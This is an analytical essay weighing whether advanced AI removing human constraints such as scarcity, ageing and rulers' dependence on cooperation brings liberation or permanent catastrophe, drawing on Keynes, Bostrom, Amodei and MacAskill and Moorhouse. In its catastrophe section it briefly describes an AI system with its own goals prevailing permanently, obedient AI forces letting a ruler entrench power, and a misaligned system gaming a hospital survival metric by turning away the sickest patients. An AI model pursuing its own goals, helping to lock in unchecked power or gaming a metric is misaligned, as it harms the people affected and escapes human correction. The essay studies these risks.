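# If Advanced AI Removes Human Constraints: The Case for Liberation and the Case for Irreversible Catastrophe

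## The constraints in question and the two arguments about removing them

Whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would free humanity or ruin it is largely a question about constraints, the limits that human nature or circumstance puts on what people can have, feel, know or impose on others. Hunger and old age are constraints, and so is a king's inability to collect taxes by himself. Some writers expect AI far more capable than people to lift most of these limits and leave everyone better off. Others agree that it could lift them but fear the result, because a limit that makes one person miserable may also stop another from ruling the world forever.

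Both expectations are older than the technology. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century the struggle for subsistence would cease to be humanity's main problem, and he thought "with dread" of the readjustment. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued, in a passage that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes, that a machine better than any person at all intellectual activities could design better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected culture to evolve independently of human biology, through generations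 of ever more capable machines. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a superintelligent machine could end disease, poverty and ageing, or it could serve only the few people who built it.

### Terms

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, define it more exactly as AI that performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Bostrom points out that Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess.

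An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its designers or users intend. If told to raise a hospital's survival rate, an aligned system would improve the treatment, while a misaligned one might turn away the sickest patients. The intended goals need not be good, so a robot police force that carries out a dictator's every order is also aligned. In *Possible Futures*, the software writer Fernando Borretti (2026) calls this intent alignment and distinguishes it from value alignment, in which the AI follows an impersonal system of values.

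Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which civilisation has invented almost every useful technology. A mature civilisation could, for example, cure nearly every disease that the laws of nature allow anyone to cure, and it would gain little from further research. A civilisation's trajectory is the path of its value over its whole future. On a graph of value over time, a world war followed by full recovery appears as a deep but temporary dip, while a caste system that nobody can ever abolish lowers the line permanently.

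An existential catastrophe is extinction, or the permanent loss of most of civilisation's potential even if people survive. An asteroid that killed everyone would qualify, as would the unending caste system if it prevented most of what civilisation could have achieved.

### Decades of change in years

The constraints would probably last a good while yet if technology kept its usual pace. The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI can do AI research, producing better AI that can do it better still. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, whereas on the trends of early 2025 the number of AI systems of a given ability that the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year, tenfold from efficiency and two-and-a-half-fold from extra computing power. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total effort grows at something like AI's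 rate. Progress rises less than proportionally with effort, so they use a model from growth economics in which technology grows at the rate αS^λA^(−β). S is research effort, A is the current level of technology and α is a constant; λ = 0.75 reflects the duplicated work of many researchers in parallel, and β = 2.4 reflects the fact that easy discoveries come first. To make progress ten times faster, effort must jump about 21-fold and then grow by 40% a year to hold that speed. A century's worth of progress in a decade therefore takes roughly a 600-fold increase in effort over that decade, and even their conservative scenario has effort growing fivefold every year. Slow experiments such as drug trials would hold some fields back, though in their view not by enough to prevent a century's progress in a decade overall. Human deliberation is harder to speed up. They calculate that if the last century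 had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

By December 2026 AI had taken over much of the labour of AI research, while people still chose its direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the software tasks its models could complete had grown from about four minutes of human work in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. In one experiment, AI agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records 3.1 agent-workdays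 for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August, and an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a likely speed-up in mathematics, with paper submissions doubling in some areas in under a year, but the value of the additional work was hard to quantify. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the probability that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, some observers expect rapid acceleration and others expect a mundane extension of existing practice.

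### Five kinds of constraint

Material scarcity is the oldest worry. Keynes called the struggle for subsistence the most pressing problem of the whole biological kingdom since life began. Ageing and death come next. They cause suffering and destroy what a person has learned. Moravec complained that too many "hard-earned aspects of our mental existence" die with us.

Evolved drives are motives and feelings shaped by natural selection, such as desire for status, tribal loyalty, fear, and the tendency to get used to good fortune quickly. They can keep people unhappy or in conflict even when they have plenty. Limited knowledge is a separate constraint from limited wealth. A millionaire in 1900 could not buy penicillin for a child with a bacterial infection, because nobody had discovered it yet.

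The remaining constraint is that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even a dictator relies on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and put down uprisings, and that those supporters can desert. This dependence constrains good rulers as well as bad ones, since a government with an excellent vaccination plan cannot carry it out if its officials and nurses stay at home.

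### The argument for liberation

The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. These constraints cause most human misery and conflict.
2. Advanced AI can remove them.
3. Those with the power to remove them will do so for everyone.
4. Nothing of greater worth is lost.

If all four hold, advanced AI will end most misery and conflict and leave the world better for it.

Optimists have put much of their effort into showing what AI could do. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence would probably develop technologies to eliminate ageing and disease, finely control mood and motivation, and copy human minds into computers. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and hopes for enormous advances in biology and economic development. Many pessimists agree that AI could become this powerful, and someone who doubts it has little reason to accept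 either side's conclusion.

It is harder to show that the benefits will reach everyone. Bostrom offers one reason they might. If the benefits are vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life, so a ruler or company in control of a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by being generous. But a ruler may still refuse for other reasons, such as that poor people are easier to govern. Earlier productivity gains are a discouraging precedent. Keynes imagined a fifteen-hour week, but according to Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost*, he did not foresee that the well-off would take most of the gains made since the 1980s. Who gets the benefits also depends on who holds power while AI research is being automated. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful scenarios, finds that they tend to skip this dangerous period, when control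 is still unsettled, and describe only the world that follows.

Keynes thought that evolution had fitted people, with all their deepest instincts, to solve the economic problem, and that solving it would deprive them of their traditional purpose. Bostrom feared a "false utopia", which looks desirable now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. Both worries concern the quality of life once the burdens are gone, whereas the opposing argument concerns a loss of protection.

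### The argument for catastrophe

A constraint is a burden in so far as it keeps people from living well. It is a check in so far as it stops anyone from gaining unlimited power, or stops any state of affairs from becoming permanent. The same constraint can be both, and the opposing argument starts there:

1. Some of the constraints are also checks on power and on permanence.
2. Advanced AI can remove the checks along with the burdens.
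3. Whoever or whatever then prevails may never be displaced.
4. The outcome may be far worse than it could have been.

It follows that removing the constraints could bring about an existential catastrophe. This conclusion is easier to establish than the optimistic one because it is about what could happen rather than what will happen. If, for illustration, each of the four steps has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is one in sixteen, which is alarming for an irreversible loss. An optimist who gives each of the four optimistic premises a nine in ten chance, given the ones before it, can claim only about a two in three chance that all four are true.

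Some human constraints limit the harm people can do. Scarcity limits the size of arsenals, and MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that an industrial base many times larger than today's could build nuclear stockpiles larger by a similar factor. Ignorance prevents most people from engineering plagues, but cheaper gene synthesis would lower the expertise required. Evolved drives make people, in Bostrom's words, "rarely willing slaves", whereas an AI could have serving one particular person as its highest goal and no desire to revolt. A ruler with an army of such systems would not need human soldiers.

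Ageing is the clearest example of a constraint that both harms and protects people. It kills everyone who does not die of something else first, and few people who have watched a parent decline would call it a blessing. But it also ensures that every tyrant eventually dies. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and three years later Spaniards approved a democratic constitution. This check is unreliable because a regime can outlive its founder, as in North Korea, where power has passed from father to son to grandson. Still, each succession gives heirs a chance to quarrel or a reformer a chance to take power, and old age would never force a succession if rulers did not age. Violence might not force one either. Moravec (1989) wrote in *After Life*, with explorers in mind, that enough widely scattered copies of a mind would make its permanent death highly unlikely, and a dictator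 could keep copies too.

An optimist can answer that ageing does far too much harm to be justified as a limit on how long leaders rule, and that a society that cured it could rely on elections and term limits instead. This is a good answer as long as someone can enforce those limits. Enforcement depends on officials and soldiers refusing to serve a president in an illegal third term, and AI may remove the ruler's need for their cooperation. So it matters a great deal whether several checks disappear together. Curing ageing would be much less dangerous in a country whose leaders still needed willing subordinates than in one with a fully automated police force.

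What prevails could be a person, but it could also be an AI system with its own goals, a set of values that nobody can revise any more (known as lock-in), or competition so fierce that no one can risk leaving it. This could happen without anyone dying. Bostrom's later classification of existential catastrophes has four kinds: extinction; permanent stagnation far below what technology allows; a technological maturity that is irredeemably flawed; and a technological maturity that civilisation reaches and then ruins. People could survive in all but the first. Borretti's map of possible futures likewise includes a world state ruled by whoever operates an obedient superintelligence, and an underclass that cannot rise because AI does almost all the jobs. People in such a world might be well fed and healthy, and live for centuries.

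Even the word "permanent" may be too strict. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a stable global totalitarian regime that a revolution would have only a very small chance of overthrowing. Humanity would keep its potential in the strict sense, because a better future would still be possible, but it would have lost most of the value it could reasonably expect from the future.

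## Freedom from scarcity: what AI could make plentiful and what would stay scarce

In 1930, Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He based this largely on compound interest, since capital that grows at 2% a year multiplies about seven and a half times in a century. Output per head in Britain and the United States has risen within that range, despite a world war, which he had assumed would not happen. He also predicted a fifteen-hour working week, but most full-time employees in rich countries still work 35 hours or more. Forecasts about AI also combine claims about how much an economy can produce with claims about what people will get out of it, and production can grow as predicted without people benefiting in the ways predicted.

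### Amodei's forecast, field by field

The most detailed case for abundance is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in optimism, though he writes that he usually talks about risks, partly because an AI company that praises AI can sound like a propagandist. He assumes a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what would happen in the five to ten years after such a system exists.

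His method comes from economics. Extra intelligence speeds up a task only until something else runs short, just as an air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing from another pilot. He lists five possible limits. Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and habits slow things down, and physical limits such as the speed of light cannot be changed.

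In biology, he estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress, and that AI could make such discoveries ten times as fast. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. He concludes that 50 to 100 years of progress could fit into five to ten, but doubts that a century could fit into one year, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He is less worried about clinical trials, which are slow mostly because the typical new drug barely works and researchers need huge samples to detect any effect. Regulators approved the more effective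 COVID vaccines in nine months.

Amodei expects this to bring prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a possible 95% cut in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. The lifespan forecast has the weakest support. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. But much of that rise came from saving children, as he acknowledges, and keeping people alive to 150 would take quite different medicine. His better evidence is that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%.

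He is less sure about poverty. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, helped by inventions that need little organisation, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. At that rate, an income of $2,000 would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the ten-year figure is close to China's level, and population growth would make income per head lower.

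Amodei cites as precedent the East Asian economies that grew at about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. Schram (2024), in *The AI Development Fallacy*, answers with decades of failed top-down development schemes, and argues that mobile phones did less for poor communities than people hoped because skills, infrastructure and working institutions were missing. Schram counts the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops from the 1960s, among the failures, while Amodei wants a second one because the first saved millions from hunger. Growth of 20% a year probably cannot happen under a bad government, though a new seed or vaccine can still do a lot of good there. Amodei also names corruption and weak institutions as obstacles.

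Other readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will stay just above the level of the best humans for the whole five to ten years, without explaining why it would stop there. Amodei would reply that the same five limits would still constrain a more intelligent AI, which is plausible for drug trials but much less so for mathematics.

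It is too early to judge most of these forecasts. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in early 2026 he still thought it might be one or two years away. Part of his description has come true. By December 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, though people still directed most of their research. The medical forecasts are counted from the arrival of the full system, so the earliest cannot be checked until the 2030s. The clearest speed-ups so far are in software and mathematics, where nobody has to wait for cells to grow. That pattern follows from Amodei's list of limits, and for the same reason success in mathematics is weak evidence of how soon anyone will cure cancer.

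### Machines that make machines

Faster invention does not by itself make goods plentiful. Someone has to mine the copper and build the factories, and so far that has required people. Extra machines are also less useful without extra workers to run them. A taxi firm with ten drivers, for example, gains little from an eleventh car. In a standard growth model where capital earns 30% of income, doubling all machines and buildings with the same workforce raises output by only about 23%.

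MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this limit to disappear once robots can do skilled manual work. Robots could then build the mines, power plants and factories that produce more robots, and the industrial base would grow itself. Economists describe such an economy with the equation

Y = AK

where Y is output per year, K is the stock of capital, and A is the output each unit of capital produces in a year (a different quantity from the A in the research equation of the previous section). Twice the capital gives twice the output. If people reinvest a share s of output, and a share d of the capital wears out each year, capital grows by sAK − dK, so the growth rate is

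g = sA − d.

If an economy invests 30% of its output (s = 0.3), loses 5% of its capital to wear each year (d = 0.05), and produces 0.3 units of output a year per unit of capital (A = 0.3), then its growth rate is g = sA − d = 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, or 4% a year, and output doubles in about 18 years. If better machines raise A to 1, output grows 25% a year and doubles in about three years.

When machines can do all the work, A stays constant as capital grows, and any invention that raises A makes the economy grow faster from then on. In the standard model of today's economy, with the same numbers and no new technology, A falls as capital grows because each machine has fewer workers to run it. Growth stops when A reaches d/s, about 0.17. By then capital has grown 2.3-fold and output only 29%.

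The result depends heavily on how long machines last. If they wear out or go obsolete in four years instead of twenty, d rises to 0.25, and growth with A = 1 drops from 25% to 5%. Computer equipment lasts about four years, so rapid industrial expansion needs machines that are very productive as well as autonomous.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots might pay for themselves quickly. A $100,000 robot running around the clock could work about as many hours as five people. If each of those people would cost $50,000 a year, and the robot costs $25,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in less than six months. This holds only for the first robots, since later ones would drive down the wages that make them profitable. But robots should also get cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number made. If robot costs fell at the same rate, a 100,000-fold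 increase in the number made would cut the cost of a robot by about 97.5%.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* avoids the problem of falling wages by measuring growth in physical quantities. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast all industries could expand together if labour cost nothing. It finds that physical output could double roughly every year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with a physicist, reports the same figure from the same method, even with heavy regulation. *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year for robot factories using present physical technology. This would follow an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises output perhaps tenfold.

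In the formula, annual doubling means sA − d = 1. With d = 0.05 and a saving rate like today's, s = 0.3, this requires A = 3.5. If society reinvested 70% of its output, A = 1.5 would be enough. The estimates therefore describe what an economy could do if its owners prioritized growth over most other things. In the Forethought interview, the physicist argues that competition would push them to do so, because a country that didn't would soon have a much smaller economy than one that did.

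### If one task in ten stays slow

All of this assumes that machines do every task. Suppose instead that a treatment costs $1,000, of which $900 pays for tasks that AI makes free and $100 for tasks that only a nurse can do, and that every treatment needs both in fixed proportion. The money that used to buy one treatment now buys ten, and further improvements in AI cannot raise that number. In general, if tasks that make up a share b of the cost cannot improve, and nothing can replace them, output can grow to at most 1/b times its original level, which is tenfold when b is 10% and a hundredfold when b is 1%.

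A tenfold increase is still large. Spread over thirty years, it would mean growth of 8% a year, after which growth would stop. Growth close to annual doubling could last three or four years at most.

Optimists can dispute either assumption. Proportions are seldom fixed, since a pill can replace both an operation and the nurse who assists with it. Most of the effort to automate will also go into the remaining tenth, because that is where people will spend their money. Farming, by contrast, shrank to less than 1% of American GDP as it became far more productive. Economists call this shift of spending towards sectors with slow productivity growth the Baumol effect, and it makes the last human tasks very expensive and therefore very tempting to replace.

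Research has bottlenecks too. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a variant of their model, credited to the economist Philip Trammell, in which AI finishes all the work that can run in parallel but must wait for experiments that have to be done in sequence. Ten million times as much research effort then raises progress to about 20% a year, roughly thirteen times today's 1.5%. This figure doesn't account for easy discoveries running out. When they include that effect, they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. They still think such rapid progress is more likely than not, because some fields need few experiments and AI would design much better experiments in the others.

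The policy analyst Samuel Hammond projects productivity growth of 5 to 10% a year through the late 2030s, with infrastructure and regulation holding it down, according to TBPN Digest's *AI, inequality, and the 22nd century* (2026). At that rate, the same workers and machines would produce 1.6 to 2.6 times as much after a decade. This seems a more reasonable expectation for the next ten years than annual doubling, which requires robots to replace almost all physical labour first. Growth could stay in Hammond's range for years, then speed up sharply once machines take over the last human tasks.

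### What stays scarce

Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above other people. He thought an economy could satisfy the absolute needs but suspected that the relative ones were insatiable. This may be part of why the fifteen-hour work week he predicted never came. The economist Fred Hirsch later coined the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how one's share compares with everyone else's.

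Some things would stay scarce however rich people became. If a bay has only one house on its headland and everyone's income rises a thousandfold, the same family still gets the house, at a thousand times the price. Technology could provide a million better houses and a perfect simulation of the view, but neither would satisfy a buyer who wants the actual headland. High rank is also scarce, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth for income, beauty or anything else.

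The supply of status is a little less fixed than the supply of land, since every new chess club can have its own champion. Amodei observes that most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He expects people to keep taking up hard projects that an AI could do better, which is also his main answer to the worry about purpose without work. Political authority cannot be expanded in this way. If one party gains control of a parliament, another loses it, however wealthy the country becomes, so free food will not stop people from fighting over who governs.

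Energy and matter would run out much later, though perhaps sooner than one might think. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times as much energy as the world uses now. The panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and expected deposits, but ordinary rock contains thousands of times that amount in lower concentrations. Waste heat is a harder limit to avoid. If fusion plants released half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, they would warm the planet by tens of degrees without emitting any greenhouse gas. Humanity now releases about 0.01% as much power as that sunlight, so reaching half would take a 5,000-fold increase, or about twelve years if energy use doubled every year.

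Solar farms in space could raise the limit on energy use to a billion times the present level, which is thirty doublings. After that, growth depends on reaching new stars. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at best with the cube of time, and any steady rate of doubling eventually outpaces that. The growth described by the equation Y = AK could therefore last a long time, but it would end once scarce land and energy limited output as scarce labour does today.

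### From plenty to plenty for everyone

Most people get their share of what an economy produces by selling their labour. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines take over tasks, starting with the simplest. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. But investment makes the machines' output plentiful, so the tasks people still do become more valuable, which raises wages. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they may start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment. Wages could therefore rise for years before the collapse, giving workers little warning.

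The robot in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example shows where wages might end up. At an interest rate of 25%, financing a $100,000 robot costs $25,000 a year, and running it costs another $25,000. Since it does the work of five people, no employer would pay a person more than about $10,000 a year for the same job, and that figure falls as robots get cheaper. Amodei replies that comparative advantage will keep people employed for a while. Even an AI that is better at everything has limited time, so it makes sense to leave some tasks to humans. This is correct, but it guarantees only that people can find something to do, not that they will earn enough to live on. Amodei agrees that once AI is cheap enough, the current economic system will stop making sense.

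Wages can also rise while labour's share of income shrinks. If output grows a hundredfold and workers' share falls from 60% to 1%, their total earnings still rise by two-thirds. Korinek and Suh focus on the level of wages, while *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, is mostly about who owns the capital that earns the rest of the income.

They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated machines, each machine earned less and the workers who ran it earned more, which limited inequality. Full automation would remove that limit. Suppose two families each own $1 million that earns 20% a year, and one reinvests half of its income while the other reinvests three-quarters. After fifty years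 the first has about $117 million and the second about $1.1 billion, and the gap keeps widening. The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses a milder version of this argument, in which equally good AI advisers give everyone the same return and the ranking of fortunes stays as it is today.

Income and wealth are already unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 that one person has everything, American incomes score 0.42 and American wealth 0.75. Shares in public companies, which automation would make more valuable, score above 0.9. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which contributes nothing to automated production. Trammell and Patel think income inequality could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved and invested alike. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63.

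Poor countries have caught up in the past by importing machines and know-how that made their workers more productive. If workers no longer matter, Trammell and Patel expect catch-up to slow or end. Natural resources would not make up for this, since they earn only about 5% of world income. This contradicts Amodei's hope of 20% growth in the developing world. It doesn't undermine his health forecasts, because a country with nothing to sell can still receive vaccines, but the growth he hopes for would probably have to come from gifts or foreign investment.

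According to TBPN Digest, the technology analyst Ben Thompson responds to the essay in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* by asking why inequality should matter if robots make everything you want, though he grants that people dwell on how they compare with others. The spenders with their $117 million support that last point. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, so they would gain nothing from returns on wealth, however high. If their wages collapse too, they will be unable to afford food and rent unless somebody shares the abundance with them.

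In an economy a hundred times the present size, a 1% tax would raise as much as everything produced today, so sharing would require only a low tax rate. Preventing extreme inequality would take more. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital in every country, because owners would otherwise move their robots to wherever the tax is lowest. They admit that this tax would slow growth. If it cut reinvestment from 30% of output to 20%, growth in the example with A = 1 would fall from 25% to 15%, and after thirty years the economy would be 66 times its original size instead of about 800 times. A tax on land and minerals would avoid this, since they can't be moved abroad, but it could raise no more than the 5% of income those resources earn. They expect that share to approach 100% near technological maturity, when energy and matter become scarce and their owners collect the income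 that once went to robot owners.

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects to the timing of a tax on capital. He argues that an economy with no role for labour is an extreme case, and that until it arrives, taxing capital means fewer machines per worker and so lower wages. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, questions the forecast's assumptions, including that the world will go on supporting human beings. Shares in a robot company have value only while whoever controls the robots respects the shareholders' rights.

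Albrecht's objection is strong today but weakens as automation proceeds. The obvious compromise is to pass the tax now and have it take effect only when labour's share of income falls below some threshold. A government that waited until then to legislate would be asking the owners of nearly everything to give some of it up, on behalf of people whose labour was no longer much needed and who could therefore gain little by threatening to withhold it.

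## Freedom from evolved drives: changing what people want and feel

Even if the abundance arrives and governments share it fairly, people might be only a little happier than they are today. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* recounts how the philosopher John Stuart Mill, as a depressed young man in the 1820s, asked himself whether he would be happy if all his political aims were achieved, and had to answer no.

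The usual explanation for why happiness fades is evolutionary. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and an animal that ate once and stayed content would soon starve. Pain kept our ancestors away from fire and anxiety kept them alert to predators, but lasting happiness gave them no comparable advantage. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a 1995 online manifesto published by HedWeb, the philosopher David Pearce concludes that neither wealth nor political reform can make most people happy for long while their brains stay as they are. If he is right, abundance would end hunger but leave much other misery in place.

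### How far good fortune fades

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency to return to one's usual level of well-being after a change for better or worse. Someone who gets a large pay rise may be delighted for a few months but used to it within a year. Psychologists call this usual level a person's set-point.

The most famous evidence is a small 1978 study in which Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners, 22 ordinary people and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 and the ordinary people at 3.8, a difference that could easily be chance. The accident victims averaged 3.0. Pearce's *The Abolitionist Project* (HedWeb, 2007) says that people are typically no less happy six months after such an accident than before it, but these figures don't support that claim. They suggest that the effect of good luck on happiness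 fades more completely than the effect of bad luck.

Even the effects of good luck may last longer than Brickman's study implied. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won, and the gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. The money therefore changed how people judged their lives more than how they felt, which partly supports Pearce, whose claim is about feelings.

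Other changes can also have lasting effects, and *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites unemployment and marriage as examples. Some apparent adaptation may come from the questionnaires. A man who rates his life 7 out of 10 both before and after losing a leg may have lowered his idea of what a 10 is. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* looked for adaptation in ten-year plots of people's life satisfaction. Of 1,127 people whose plots had moved enough to count, only 147 met even a loose definition of returning to where they started.

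### What twins reveal about temperament

The other half of the argument is that set-points are partly inherited. Researchers estimate how much by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If A is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, and C the share that comes from growing up in the same home, the expected correlations are

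r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C.

Skaug, Waaktaar and Torgersen (2026), in *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence*, asked Norwegian twins to rate their lives on a ladder from worst possible to best possible at average ages of about 15, 17 and 20. In the first survey, the correlation was 0.50 for identical twins and 0.21 for fraternal twins. The fraternal correlation is slightly less than half the identical one, which indicates no effect of shared environment (C), and the fitted model attributed 48% of the variation to additive genetic effects (A). That share was 46% in the second survey and 26% in the third. Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, pooled studies covering about 56,000 people and found an average heritability of 36%, though individual estimates ranged from 0 to 64%.

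Genes matter more for the part of well-being that lasts. About 40% of the differences in well-being between the Norwegian twins persisted through all three surveys, and genes accounted for 81% of that part. Bad events reported in one survey explained at most 1% of the changes in well-being by the next. However, the surveys were about two years apart, so they could have missed an unhappy year in between. The researchers also counted a parent's death the same as any other event.

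Twin studies cannot show, as Pearce concludes, that biology sets a limit on happiness that better circumstances cannot raise, because they explain why people differ and not how happy people are overall. Genes account for most of the differences in height within a rich country, yet the average height of European men rose by about 11 centimetres in a century as nutrition and health improved. Better circumstances could likewise make everybody happier, even if cheerful people remained happier than gloomy ones. The evidence does support the weaker claim that a fortunate temperament is a large and lasting advantage that money cannot reliably buy.

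### Pearce's gradients of well-being

Pearce wants to give everyone that advantage and then go much further. He considers three methods. Electrodes in the brain's reward centres ("wireheading") produce pleasure that does not wear off, but a uniformly blissful person stops responding to the world and has no wish to raise children. Better drugs would be more flexible, though people would have to take them from childhood. He prefers the third method, gene editing, so that people are born happier. His model is the small minority of people who are hyperthymic, meaning they are nearly always in high spirits without being manic. They also tend to be energetic and productive.

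His central idea is that useful behaviour depends on differences in feeling, so that no feeling has to be bad. In an interview, Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he pictures today's feelings on a scale from −10 to +10 and an engineered scale from +70 to +100. The simplest way to convert one into the other is

new feeling = 85 + 1.5 × old feeling.

A severe burn moves from −10 to 70, a dull afternoon from 0 to 85, and the best evening of someone's life from 10 to 100. The order of people's preferences stays the same. Someone who likes Mozart more than Beethoven still does, and someone with a hand on a hot stove still pulls it away, because 85 is better than 70.

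The formula leaves out choices between having an experience and having none, for which the zero point matters. A patient in agony may prefer unconsciousness to another hour awake, but nobody whose worst hour is +70 would. Pearce would count this as a success. The harder question is whether a brain can treat a pleasant state as an emergency. A Scottish woman, Jo Cameron, has a rare mutation that leaves her almost free of pain and anxiety. She is cheerful and has led an ordinary life, but she has often burned herself without noticing until she smelled the burning. Pearce could answer that she lacks the signal as well as the suffering, and that he wants to keep the signal, but nobody yet knows how to separate the two.

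Pearce admits that this is far off. In the manifesto he allows about a thousand years to abolish suffering, and in 2025 he complained that the treatment of mood had hardly advanced in three or four decades, probably because the brain system most involved in pleasure is also the one most involved in addiction. The wait would be shorter if biology advanced by a century in a decade, as Amodei forecasts. Pearce hopes that editing a handful of genes would help immensely, but ordinary differences in mood seem to come from very many genes with tiny effects, so Cameron's case may be a poor guide to what a few edits can do.

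Bostrom has a similar goal but worries more about how to reach it. In *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), he writes as a possible future self who urges present-day humans to make three changes: secure life against ageing and disease, expand the mind, and raise well-being. The future self claims that the best moment of the reader's life is no closer to what he has than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. But he also warns that "all emotions have a function", and recommends going easy on "paradise-engineering" until people have the wisdom to do it right. Expanding the mind therefore comes before raising well-being. One reason for this order is that people who have already removed all their dissatisfaction may have little reason to notice that the change went wrong.

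### Making people kinder

Other drives mainly harm other people. Pearce describes the desire for status as a zero-sum game with many losers. He thinks biotechnology could expand empathy and promote trust by increasing the release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Such changes are called moral enhancement. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu make a more urgent case for it in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human moral feelings evolved in small groups and are too narrow for a world in which a few people can kill millions.

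Changing what people want and feel could remove a kind of scarcity that economic growth cannot. If nobody minded being in the bottom half, the shortage of high rank would not hurt anyone.

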